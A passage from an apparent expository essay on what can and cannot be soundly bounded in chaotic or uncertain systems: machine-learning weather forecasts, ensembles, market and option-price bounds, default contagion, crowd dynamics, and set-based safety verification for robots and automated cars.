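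The limits in the last three rows come from the precision of the computation, not from the weather. Graphics processors run these networks at reduced precision, which can introduce errors larger than the tiny errors in the starting conditions. The resulting noise was spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it was raining. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the models ran on CPUs.

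Current forecasts do not seem to suffer, because their starting errors are a thousand times larger and all the models handle errors of that size realistically. But a sound enclosure of Pangu-Weather's trajectories could still be badly misleading. It would suggest that better instruments could extend the horizon indefinitely, which would be true of the network but, if ICON is accurate, false of the atmosphere.

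In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the missing growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on a simple Lorenz system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well, but its errors grew at the same rate however small they were. When a network with the same architecture was trained on all the variables at the solver's own time step, smaller errors grew faster, as in the real system, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

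This explains why the first network can be more accurate but less faithful to the physics. It learned the average effect of the fast variables but not the errors they introduce into the slow ones. Its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

The evidence from a full weather model is weaker. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions with different time steps. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues shortened the step from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow fast and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. However, the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and was designed only to fill gaps between longer steps, so some of the lost skill may be accumulated model error. The faster error growth also produced too much variance at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

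They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because motions that friction quickly damps grow explosively when time is reversed. Yet a network trained on daily reanalysis recovered past weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. The network had evidently learned a system much smoother than the atmosphere.

Some newer networks produce sets of possible forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for the same date in June 2021. At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more, the spread among forecasts grew realistically. At 400 kilometres, only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with a spread small enough to test for fast growth, and it showed none. The other three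 started with about as much spread as physics allows at that scale, so the test was inconclusive for them.

### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by working backwards from known outcomes. They ran a forecast with GraphCast, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error. They adjusted the starting state and repeated the process about 400 times, gradually extending the forecast from 2 days to 14.

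Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. An extension to 32 days, with more digits of precision, covered 61 of the dates. Those forecasts kept a useful level of skill for 27.5 days and some measurable skill for 33.

Vonich and Hakim argue that this would be hard to explain if small-scale errors limited forecasts of large-scale weather to two weeks. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent those small motions, yet its forecasts tracked the real atmosphere for a month. Small motions may therefore affect large ones only weakly. The adjustments were no larger than typical measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which is physically sensible.

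But the adjustments also corrected GraphCast's own faults. Four days into the forecast, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of that difference has technical causes, such as Pangu-Weather's different inputs.

A larger difficulty is that chaos makes this kind of search easier. In GraphCast, the distance between nearby states doubles each day, so a tiny, well-chosen change can alter a forecast greatly over two weeks. Longer windows needed finer adjustments, so the 32-day search required more digits. The experiment therefore resembles shadowing, and like shadowing it cannot replace a sound bound, because it shows that some GraphCast trajectory follows the real weather for a month, but not that anyone could have identified that trajectory beforehand. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding such states in real time remains an open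 problem.

### What an ensemble provides

Forecasting centres already deal with this uncertainty by running many forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble has 50, each with a slightly different starting state. If ten of them show a storm coming ashore, the centre can report a probability of about 20%. The probabilities are calibrated if storms given a 20% chance of coming ashore do so about 20% of the time.

Ensembles are useful well inside the two-week limit. That limit is only an average, as *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) stresses, and a single forecast sometimes fails much sooner. Users can see when this is likely from a wide spread between the ensemble's 50 forecasts.

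Calibrated probabilities are often enough to make a decision. If protecting a harbour costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of storm damage, protecting it saves money on average whenever the probability of the storm is above 5%.

They are not sound bounds, though, because the ensemble contains only 50 of the possible trajectories. An event with a true probability of 2% will be absent from all 50 forecasts about 36% of the time, even if the model is perfect and the forecasts are independent samples.

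Calibration also depends on past cases, so it may fail in conditions that have rarely or never occurred. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on this by Qiang Sun and others. Sun's group trained one version of FourCastNet on all the reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without hurricanes or typhoons of categories 3 to 5. They then had both versions forecast real category 5 storms.

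The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained on strong storms in other ocean basins did better, so a network can apply what it has learned in one region to another.

Neither an ordinary accuracy score nor a sound enclosure of the network's forecasts would have revealed the fault. If a model always makes the storm too weak, a correct bound on its forecasts can exclude the winds that actually occur.

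### The size of a sound enclosure

The predictability studies described here all compare simulations, and none computes a sound enclosure. Even the system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables is much larger than those the validated solvers in earlier sections handled, such as the three Lorenz equations or the 15 stored modes in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky proof.

For ECMWF's model, memory alone would be a serious obstacle. To control the wrapping effect, a solver has to record how each variable depends on the starting value of every variable. With just one variable at each of 900 million grid points, that is about 8 × 10¹⁷ numbers, or 6.5 million terabytes. Storing only a lower and an upper bound for each variable would be easy, but those bounds would widen rapidly, as the rotating box did.

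Forecast models also contain simplified rules for processes too small for the grid, and some of these rules switch on or off at a threshold. A Taylor expansion does not work across a switch, so the solver would have to split the set there. An enclosure of the model would also not cover the model's difference from the real atmosphere without a proved limit on the model's error, which ensemble experiments do not provide.

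### Bounds for a particular storm

Some statements about the weather can be established without tracking how it evolves. An energy budget, for instance, limits the total kinetic energy of the winds, because the atmosphere can convert no more than the energy it receives and stores. But it sets only a loose limit on the wind at any one place. The winds of the whole atmosphere carry roughly 7 × 10²⁰ joules, and the energy budget alone would allow all of it to gather in a column of air 100 kilometres in radius, where the wind could reach about 2 kilometres per second.

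A physical maximum for hurricane wind speed is more useful. Kerry Emanuel's theory of potential intensity treats a hurricane as a heat engine that takes heat from the warm sea and releases it in the cold upper air. The two temperatures and the humidity set a ceiling on the wind speed, typically around 80 metres per second over very warm water. Engineers can use this ceiling when designing sea walls or roofs. However, the theory assumes a steady, symmetrical storm, and simulated storms sometimes exceed the ceiling, so it is not a sound bound. It also does not show whether an approaching storm will come near the ceiling.

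Long-run averages are even less informative about a single storm. Bounds on average rainfall or wind, similar to those on convective heat transport, could help to check a climate model. But if the long-run mean wind speed at a harbour were proved to be at most 8 metres per second, it would follow only that winds above 40 metres per second blow at most a fifth of the time. That would not help in deciding whether to close the harbour on a given day.

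That decision depends on where the storm will go and how strong it will be on arrival. Track forecasts have improved so much that, according to Zhang and colleagues, the average five-day error for Atlantic storms in 2016 was smaller than the two-day error in 1990. Intensity forecasts may have their own limit, but Kieu (2021), in *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity*, notes that the many sources of error in real forecasts make this hard to establish.

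A limit on a storm's speed can give a useful bound on when it arrives. If the storm's centre is 2,000 kilometres away and cannot travel faster than 30 metres per second, it needs at least 18 hours to arrive. This holds whatever the winds do, provided the speed limit is right. A harbour master could use the bound to decide whether there is time to finish unloading a ship, but would still need the ensemble forecast to decide whether to send for the next one.

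## Markets: bounds without a trusted equation of motion

There is no law of share prices comparable to the laws of fluid flow that weather models start from. Economists have many models of prices, and a solver could enclose the trajectories of any of them, but the bound would apply to the model and might have little to do with the market.

Markets lack a trusted equation of motion partly because prices depend on what people expect them to be. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, calls any dynamic economic system an expectations feedback system. Suppose a share now at 100 is forecast to stay there all week and then jump to 110. Traders who believe the forecast buy today, which raises the price at once and makes the forecast wrong. Forecasting a storm, by contrast, does not change its course. A complete model of a market would have to include every trader's beliefs about the market,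 and Hommes thinks it virtually impossible to know them all.

### Is there chaos in price data?

If prices followed a hidden deterministic rule with only a few variables, someone might recover the rule and enclose its trajectories, but the evidence for such a rule is weak. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) summarises studies on both sides. One study checked daily stock indices in major countries for moments when a series returns close to an earlier state, as chaotic systems often do, and found clear nonlinearity but no chaos. Another reported signs of chaos in all 12 currency pairs it examined, even in daily data.

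Those who suspect that markets are chaotic argue that infrequent sampling removes the evidence. If small differences double every few minutes, prices a day apart will look independent even if a deterministic rule connects them.

*Detecting Stochasticity in Discrete Signals via Nonparametric Excursion Theorem* (2026) used a different test, which counts how often a series makes swings larger than a given size. For a diffusion, the continuous random motion in standard finance models, the count should fall roughly as the inverse square of the size, which gives a slope of −2 on a log-log plot. The slope was −2.11 for a month of minute-by-minute Bitcoin returns and −1.61 for ten years of daily returns on an S&P 500 fund. The test classifies both as diffusions, but it accepts any slope between −2.5 and −1. The paper also applied the test to returns, whereas in the standard models the price diffuses.

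More data may not settle whether a market series is chaotic or random. *Estimating the predictability of economic and financial time series* (2012) cites Kyrtsou and Serletis, who estimated a clearly negative Lyapunov exponent from daily returns on the US–Canadian dollar rate. They remarked that noise acting on the dynamics makes it impossible to tell noisy chaos from pure randomness. A sound bound would require the equation of motion and a limit on the noise, and none of these tests provides either.

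### The Brock–Hommes model

In 1998 William Brock and Cars Hommes published a market model in which the traders' own choices can produce chaotic prices. It is still in use, and *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) includes it among its models.

Let x be the gap between the price and the fundamental value, which is the value today of all expected future dividends. With R equal to one plus the interest rate, the market clears when

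R·x_t = n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the gap traders of type 1 expect in the next period, n₁ is the fraction of traders of that type, and so on. Each fraction is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the profit the type made last time, minus what its forecast costs. β, called the intensity of choice, measures how readily traders switch to whatever has just made money.

The simplest version has two types of trader. Fundamentalists pay 1 per period for research and expect the gap to close, so their f is zero. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the next gap to be 1.2 times the last one. R is 1.1.

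Near the fundamental value, neither type makes much profit, so only the research cost matters, and the fraction of trend followers is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Each period multiplies a small gap by 1.2/1.1 times this fraction. The gap grows when the fraction exceeds 11/12, that is, when β exceeds ln 11, or about 2.4.

While the gap is positive, the overpriced share earns less than cash. Trend followers, who own it, lose money, and fundamentalists, who have sold it short, gain. Eventually the difference in profits exceeds the cost of research, so many traders become fundamentalists and the price falls back. Research is then no longer worth paying for, so traders return to trend following and the next bubble begins.

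Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, computed the largest Lyapunov exponent of this version and found it positive for large β. Such numerical evidence needs careful interpretation. Hommes had earlier described the price at β = 3.6 as chaotic, but Hommes and Wagener, using the same parameters, call the motion quasi-periodic, meaning it never exactly repeats but is not sensitive to its starting point.

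Whether chaos arises also depends on which traders the model contains. With fundamentalists, optimists and pessimists, prices cycle but are not chaotic. When the optimists and pessimists also follow trends, and a fourth type of trader follows only the trend, the computed Lyapunov exponent becomes positive for large β.

Brock and Hommes proved that chaos occurs in a related model, which they published in 1997. In it, producers of a crop either buy a perfect price forecast or use the last price for free. Strange attractors exist for a set of β values with positive total length, not just at isolated values. The proof assumes that the perfect forecast costs something and that the market would be unstable if everyone used the free one.

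Small disturbances make forecasts much worse, even within the model. Hommes and Wagener forecast returns in the four-type version by finding past patterns similar to the latest one and averaging what came next. On the noise-free series, this method did much better than always predicting the mean, at every horizon up to 20 periods. The method's errors rose quickly when they added noise with 5% to 40% of the variance of the prices.

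Enclosing the noise-free model would be easier than enclosing the Lorenz system, because each new state comes from an explicit formula rather than a differential equation. But the certificate would hold only for a market with exactly these types of trader and this β.

### Bounds from other prices

Some price bounds need no model of how prices move. They rely on the fact that a trader can profit without risk when two prices are inconsistent.

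A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date. In this example, the share costs 100 and pays no dividends, the call has a strike of 100 and expires in a year, and the interest rate is 4%.

The call cannot cost more than the share. If it did, a trader could sell the call, buy the share and keep the difference. A year later, the trader would hand over the share for 100 or still own it, and could not lose either way.

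The call must also cost at least 100 − 100/1.04, or 3.85. Suppose it cost only 3. A trader could borrow a share and sell it for 100, buy the call for 3, deposit 96.15 in a bank and keep the remaining 0.85. After a year the deposit has grown to 100, which is enough to buy the share back, either by exercising the call or in the market if the price there is lower.

The call's price must therefore lie between 3.85 and 100, however the share behaves. This range is too wide for most purposes. The Black–Scholes formula, which assumes that the share price follows a diffusion with known volatility, gives 9.9 at 20% annual volatility and 17.5 at 40%.

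Other traded options narrow the range. Suppose calls with strikes of 90 and 110 cost 16 and 5.60.

- If the middle call cost more than 10.80, a trader could sell two of them, buy one of each of the others and have money left over. This combination pays 10 if the share ends at 100, less on either side, and never less than zero.
- A tenth of a share plus nine-tenths of the middle call always pays at least as much as the call with a strike of 90. Hence 10 + 0.9C ≥ 16, where C is the price of the middle call, so C is at least 6.67.

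The range is now 6.67 to 10.80, about 4 wide instead of 96. The price of a put option, which gives the right to sell the share at 100, determines the call's price within this range. Buying the call and selling the put amounts to agreeing to buy the share for 100 in a year, so the call must cost exactly 3.85 more than the put.

*Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices* (Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner, 2011) extends this reasoning to options whose payoff depends on the share's price at several dates. Different models fitted to the same market data can give widely different prices for such an option. The paper instead considers every probability distribution of price paths that matches the traded prices and in which, interest aside, the expected future price always equals the current one. The lowest and highest expected payoffs under these distributions are the bounds on the option's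 price. Finding them is a linear optimisation problem with infinitely many unknowns. Its dual is a search over trading strategies, so the bounds correspond to trades that would profit if the option's price fell outside them. Tobasco and colleagues' theorem for the Lorenz system has a similar structure, with auxiliary functions in place of trades.

The guarantee depends on someone being able to make the trades. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices widen the range. If short selling is banned, only people who already own the share can enforce the lower bound, and during a trading halt nobody can enforce either bound.

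These bounds also only relate prices to one another at a single moment, so they do not limit the share's price next week. That price cannot fall below zero, because shareholders are not liable for the company's debts, but without further assumptions there is no other limit.

### Limits set by an exchange

An exchange can bound price movements by refusing trades outside a range. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Stock Trading Mechanism*, main-board shares have a daily price limit of 10% in auction trading. After n trading days, the price is therefore between 0.9ⁿ and 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, which is between 0.35 and 2.59 times for ten days.

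This enclosure of the price requires no model of the traders. The ratio of its upper to its lower end grows by a factor of 1.22 each day, as it would with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.2 per day.

| Daily limit | Range after ten days, as a multiple of the starting price | Days for which the limit rules out a fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 to 1.63 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.35 to 2.59 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.11 to 6.19 | 3 |

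The 20% limit applies to Shanghai's STAR Market, a separate board for technology companies, but not during a share's first five trading days. The main board has no limit on the first day after a company's initial or secondary share offering, or after its listing resumes. A bound must also allow for share splits and for the rounding of prices to 0.01 yuan, which matters for very cheap shares.

A daily price limit can change during the period a bound covers. Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026) reports that the limit for shares under a risk warning rose from 5% to 10% on Monday 6 July 2026. A ten-day floor calculated the previous Friday from the old limit would have been 0.60 times the starting price, when the correct figure was 0.35.

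A price limit does not guarantee that an owner can sell. If bad news makes buyers think a share is worth 40% less, the price takes five days of falling by the daily limit to get there. Until then few people will want to buy, and an owner who needs cash may be unable to sell. The limit still bounds the official price, but not what the owner could get for the share.

Circuit breakers give a weaker guarantee because they only pause trading. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that trading in South Korea stopped for 20 minutes on 6 November 2026 after the KOSPI share index fell more than 8%. It was the tenth such halt of the year. The index can still fall past the 8% threshold. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that it closed 10.84% lower on 28 July and fell more than 8%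 again the next day, a loss of at least 18% within two trading days.

Traders also react to the rules. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Sellers had reason to hurry as the threshold approached, since they might soon be unable to sell. The authorities then suspended the rule.

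### Limits on one's own losses

Someone who buys €10,000 of shares with their own money can lose at most €10,000, over any length of time and in any market. The buyer of a call option can lose at most the price paid for it. These bounds follow from the terms of the purchase, so they don't depend on a forecast.

A position limit, which caps how much a trader may hold, gives the same kind of bound. Adding a price limit tightens the bound. A trader who holds at most €1 million in shares that cannot fall more than 10% in a day can lose at most €100,000 a day.

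When a trader borrows to invest, the original stake no longer bounds the loss. If a trader puts down €10,000 and borrows another €90,000 to invest in a fund that follows the KOSPI, a one-day fall of 10.84% loses €10,840. Short selling has no maximum loss, because the price of the share that the seller has to buy back has no upper limit. A stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell once the price falls below a chosen level, does not restore the bound, because the broker sells at the next available price, which may be far lower.

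Full collateral restores the guarantee. If the seller of a put with a strike of 100 deposits 100 in cash, the deposit covers the most the seller could owe. The buyer then relies only on the safety of the deposit, not on the seller staying solvent. But the cash is tied up until the option expires, so many markets accept a smaller deposit and require more as prices move. The protection then depends on repeated checks, and it fails if the price moves too far between two of them.

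### How far defaults can spread

A bank that lends to other banks can fail because those banks fail. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) points out that classical risk management can seriously underestimate losses, because it considers each business relation separately and neglects borrowers brought down by the failure of others.

The Eisenberg–Noe model calculates the final state after all these failures. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise pays out everything it has, including what it receives from other banks. The calculation starts with every bank paying in full, then reduces the payments of those that cannot, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

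Suppose bank A owes 100 to B, B owes 100 to C, and C owes 100 to D. A has outside assets of 110, and the others have 10 each. If A's assets lose 40 in value, A can pay only 70, B pays 80 and C pays 90. Three banks default, but each of the four loses only 10 of its own capital, for a total of 40, the same as the original loss. In the basic model, the network always passes losses on without adding to them, because the creditor loses exactly what the debtor fails to pay.

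The calculation also covers a whole range of balance sheets at once. A fall in any bank's outside assets can never increase what banks pay one another, so it is enough to run the calculation with every outside asset at its lowest possible value, and this introduces no wrapping effect.

The assumption that failed banks pay out everything they have is optimistic. *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* (2016) notes that the value of a bank's assets is highly uncertain just after a default, so creditors are likely to recover very little at first. If creditors recover nothing in the example, B and C still fail, but D loses its entire 100, and the four banks' losses total 130 instead of 40.

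Even with no recovery, limits on borrowing can bound the number of failures. Suppose each bank owes other banks at most d in total and has capital of at least c, and m banks fail at the start. If k more fail as a result, each of them must have lost at least c. Those losses can come only from the debts of failed banks, which total at most (m + k)d. So kc ≤ (m + k)d, and if d is smaller than c,

k ≤ md/(c − d).

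If d is half of c, each initial failure can cause at most one more on average. If d is 90% of c, each can cause at most nine more on average, and if d is as large as c, the argument gives no limit.

The bound depends only on the two limits, so it still holds when who lends to whom changes. The Eisenberg–Noe calculation requires the whole network, and *Managing Default Contagion* warns that today's observed network may be a poor guide to future resilience. Other models treat the network as a random sample, calibrated to an observed one, and follow the defaults round by round. These models can show how resilient a type of network typically is, but they can't guarantee the resilience of a particular network.

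These calculations cover losses from unpaid debts. Shocks also spread when several banks own the same assets, when lenders withdraw funding, and when troubled banks sell assets quickly and push down their prices. To account for these forced sales, a regulator would need a lower bound on the price of every asset the banks hold. Historical data can suggest such a bound but cannot prove it.

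## Crowds and traffic: short horizons, renewed continually

People and vehicles have physical limits on how fast they can move, unlike prices, whose movements an exchange has to limit by rule. A robot or a car can use those physical limits to bound where everyone nearby could be in the next few seconds, without guessing what anyone intends. The bound grows so quickly that the machine has to compute a new one several times a second. Looking further ahead would require a trusted model of how people push, follow and avoid one another, and no such model exists yet for dense crowds.

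### Is a dense crowd chaotic?

Many pedestrian models treat behaviour as a response to forces. *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* gives each walker a preferred velocity, which other people and walls change as if they were pushing, even without contact. *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (Gu, Guiselin et al., 2025) states that such models predict individual paths accurately in small groups and that evacuation planners use them worldwide. It remains unclear which of these models suits a massive crowd.

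Force models can be extremely sensitive to a walker's position at particular moments. If a walker heads straight for a pillar, a millimetre to the left or right decides which side the repulsion pushes them to. Such moments alone are not enough to show chaos, which requires small separations to grow on average. In *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model*, Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues (2020) computed the exponent, which measures this growth, for up to two million simulated particles that align with their neighbours, and found a chaotic regime. But the particles represent a flock, and people in a packed square behave quite differently.

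Gu and colleagues filmed the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years, as more than 5,000 people filled a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. Above a density of about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in circular orbits of about 18 seconds each, with no music or signal to set the rhythm. When security staff later split the crowd in two, each half oscillated faster, because the period depends on the width of the space. Videos of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg show the same oscillation at about eight people per square metre.

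Gu and colleagues conclude that this motion is periodic and not chaotic. Their evidence is a clear peak in the frequency spectrum. The peak rules out ordinary turbulence but not a positive Lyapunov exponent, because some chaotic systems also oscillate at a nearly constant frequency. A direct test would need two crowds that start almost identical, which nobody can arrange. The speed of the Pamplona crowd also fluctuated irregularly, and the direction of rotation varied from place to place and over time. So knowing the period would not be enough to certify which way a particular group will be moving a minute later.

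Other crowds may behave differently. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) describes recordings of a disaster at the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, in which stop-and-go waves suddenly changed to irregular displacements in all directions. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes that field studies are rare, partly because data are hard to collect in dense crowds.

The explanation of the Pamplona orbits is also less certain than the measurements. Gu and colleagues model the crowd as a continuous material with a velocity and a propulsive force. As Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) explains, one term in the model turns the force away from the velocity. The force then pulls the velocity after it, so both keep rotating. The physical origin of that term is unclear. A simulation in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) suggests it may come from the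 coupling between people's legs and upper bodies. The simulation produces circular motion with a period of about 12 seconds, but only when people walk slowly and lose their balance faster than they regain it.

### Chaos from contagion in rounds

People's behaviour can also be unstable, even if their movements are not. *Round-Based Contagion Generates Chaos from Oscillatory Dynamics* (Muñoz, Nuño and Meacci, 2026) models a behaviour that most people adopt only after two contacts with adopters, while a small fraction adopt it after one. Adopters eventually give it up, and newcomers gradually replace the population. In continuous time the behaviour spreads in regular outbreaks. Newcomers accumulate for hundreds of times as long as a person typically keeps up the behaviour, and then an outbreak passes through the population in about the time that one person keeps it up.

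Muñoz and colleagues then let people change only once per round, as they might at weekly meetings, and each change affects others only from the next round on. With short rounds, the oscillation stays regular. Once a round lasts about two adoption times, a whole outbreak fits into one or two rounds. The outbreak's size then depends sharply on when in the round the conditions for it are met, and the sequence of outbreaks becomes chaotic.

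At the main parameter values, the Lyapunov exponent is 0.037 per round, and an outbreak comes about every 70 rounds. Two runs that started 10⁻⁸ apart stayed together for about six outbreaks. By the horizon rule, each extra digit of starting accuracy extends the horizon by about 62 rounds, which is less than the time between outbreaks.

This chaos has been found only in simulations. Several independent numerical tests agree on it, and Muñoz and colleagues expect that interval arithmetic could turn the evidence into a computer-assisted proof, but they have not attempted one. They used no empirical data. The model also assumes an infinitely large population. Between outbreaks the share of adopters falls as low as 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than one person in any population under 14 million, so in a real town the behaviour would probably die out before the next outbreak unless someone reintroduced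 it.

### Where a person can be in five seconds

Set-based prediction needs only limits on speed and acceleration, not any of these models. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person can be anywhere within 10 metres of their starting point after five seconds, an area of π × 10² ≈ 314 square metres. The radius grows in proportion to time, and the area in proportion to time squared. This polynomial growth is much slower than the exponential growth of errors in a chaotic system, and the bound holds whether or not the crowd is chaotic. An error of 10 centimetres in the starting position adds only 10 centimetres to the radius, however long the prediction runs.

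Even so, the bound soon becomes useless. After ten seconds it covers 1,257 square metres, more than the area of the Pamplona square. With many people, this happens much sooner. In a sparse crowd standing on a regular grid, with one person per 10 square metres, every point is within 2.2 metres of somebody, so the discs cover everything after 1.1 seconds.

A limit on acceleration helps over short times, because a walking person cannot reverse instantly. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues) uses a default limit of 0.6 metres per second squared. Under this limit, if the sensors measure a person's current velocity exactly, that person can stray from a straight, constant-speed path by at most ½ × 0.6 × t² metres in t seconds.

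| Time ahead | Area allowed by the speed limit | Area allowed by the acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12.6 m² | 0.28 m² |
| 2 s | 50 m² | 4.5 m² |
| 5 s | 314 m² | 177 m² |

The pedestrian must be in both areas, so the prediction keeps only their overlap. With the acceleration limit alone, the equations are simple enough that the reachable set can be computed exactly, without any wrapping effect. To shrink the prediction further, Koschi and colleagues assume that pedestrians follow traffic rules, for example by staying off the road except at crossings. Their program drops a rule once a pedestrian breaks it or can no longer stop in time to obey it.

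The limits have to match how people move. The predictions of Koschi and colleagues contained every recorded position of 11 pedestrians, but the sample was small, and large allowances for measurement error made the sets easier to stay inside. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) tested the same two limits on 420 people in a Zurich street. Of 20,084 predictions covering 1.6 seconds, 98.8% held. In 229 of the 241 failures the person was moving faster than 2 metres per second, and in the other 12 they changed direction too quickly.

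The limits are therefore not sound for a public street, though they might be in a factory where running is forbidden. Assuming a maximum speed of 6 metres per second would cover most runners but make the area nine times as large. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) computes smaller sets from recorded behaviour, because conventional predictions can keep two cars waiting needlessly at a zebra crossing. These sets are reliable only to the extent that the recordings are representative.

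### Keeping a way out in every cycle

A robot that can stop within a second does not need to predict where people will be in a minute. In each cycle, the planner in Liu and colleagues' system proposes a command for the next short step. The safety program adds full braking to the end of that step and computes where the robot and every pedestrian could be until the robot stops. If the robot's possible positions never touch a pedestrian's, the robot carries out the command and stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

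The prediction only has to cover the time the robot takes to brake. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared stops in one second, after 0.75 metres. A person could come 2 metres closer in that second, so the robot needs a gap of 2.75 metres, plus an allowance for delays and the width of both bodies. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second reduces the 2.75 metres to 0.43, so a slower robot can enter tighter spaces.

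Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, show by induction why such short checks can keep a car safe indefinitely. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, where it may stay. Suppose that in some cycle it is following a verified plan that ends in a safe state. In the next cycle, if the program verifies a new plan that also ends in a safe state, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car continues with the old plan, which is still safe because its check already covered everything that other road users were allowed to do in the meantime. The car is therefore safe in every cycle, although the emergency manoeuvres in their tests lasted only five seconds.

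New measurements keep the uncertainty from building up, but the car has to repeat its calculation for as long as it drives because traffic changes. Tucker had to verify only one return to the plane z = 27 to cover all time, because the Lorenz equations are fixed.

The induction fails if the car has no safe state to go to. Pek and Althoff require every plan to end in what they call an invariably safe set, from which the car can avoid collisions forever. It resembles an invariant set, except that the car has to steer or brake to stay inside it. A car following another is in such a set if it keeps a distance of at least

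v²/(2a) − u²/(2c) + vδ,

where v and a are its own speed and braking deceleration, u and c are those of the car in front, and δ is its reaction time. With the values from their road tests (both cars at 13.9 metres per second, decelerations of 4 and 5 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds), this comes to 9 metres.

The formula assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than c. If that car hits stationary traffic and stops instantly, the follower needs up to 28 metres. Pek and Althoff count this as misbehaviour by the other driver, for which their car would not be accountable. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee legal safety: the car never causes an accident while others obey the traffic rules. The guarantee for Liu and colleagues' robot, passive safety, means that the robot is never moving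 when a collision happens, though someone may still walk into it.

Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. A child behind a parked van is outside that field, so to cover such cases the program must allow for someone stepping out from any hidden area at full speed. The car must also brake as well as it does in the model, and each check must finish before the next cycle begins.

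### Tests on the road and among pedestrians

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tested online verification on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives with a BMW. In one experiment, the planner was set to choose random speeds and swerve from side to side, with a foam car standing in the lane. The safety program took over at the last moment and stopped the BMW in front of the foam car. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 drives, but the other road users were foam dummies or simulated.

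The dense-traffic test used four recorded drives by a human driver, with the checks run afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the program found a safe fallback in 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.36%. About half of the other 101 cases were unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The rest were false alarms, caused mainly by right-of-way rules missing from the model. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The figures are encouraging, but the program never controlled the car in that traffic.

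The method does not depend on how the planner works. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions made by a large language model, checking the proposed actions in turn until it verifies one.

Keeping a robot safe among pedestrians can leave it almost unable to move. Liu and colleagues simulated 60 people walking in a loop around a space of 24 by 30 metres. Moving with the flow, their robot averaged 0.92 metres per second, compared with 0.27 when using a standard safety zone that ignores which way people are walking. Moving against the flow, it averaged 0.15 and took nearly three minutes to cover 23 metres. It never hit anyone while moving, but the simulated people were also trying to avoid it.

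*HiCrowd* (2026) addresses this freezing problem by having the robot choose a group of people going its way and follow them. The robot has moved through dense crowds in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka, which is good practical evidence but doesn't establish a sound bound.

Several pedestrians can also trap a robot that relies on dodging, even if it could avoid any one of them alone. This sometimes happened in the simulations in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). Liu and colleagues' check avoids this problem because it tests a single braking manoeuvre against everyone at once. Other failures in the 2026 simulations came from pedestrians who turned more sharply than the assumed limit, or who entered the robot's 3.3-metre detection range too late for it to avoid them.

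### The 2026 traffic benchmark

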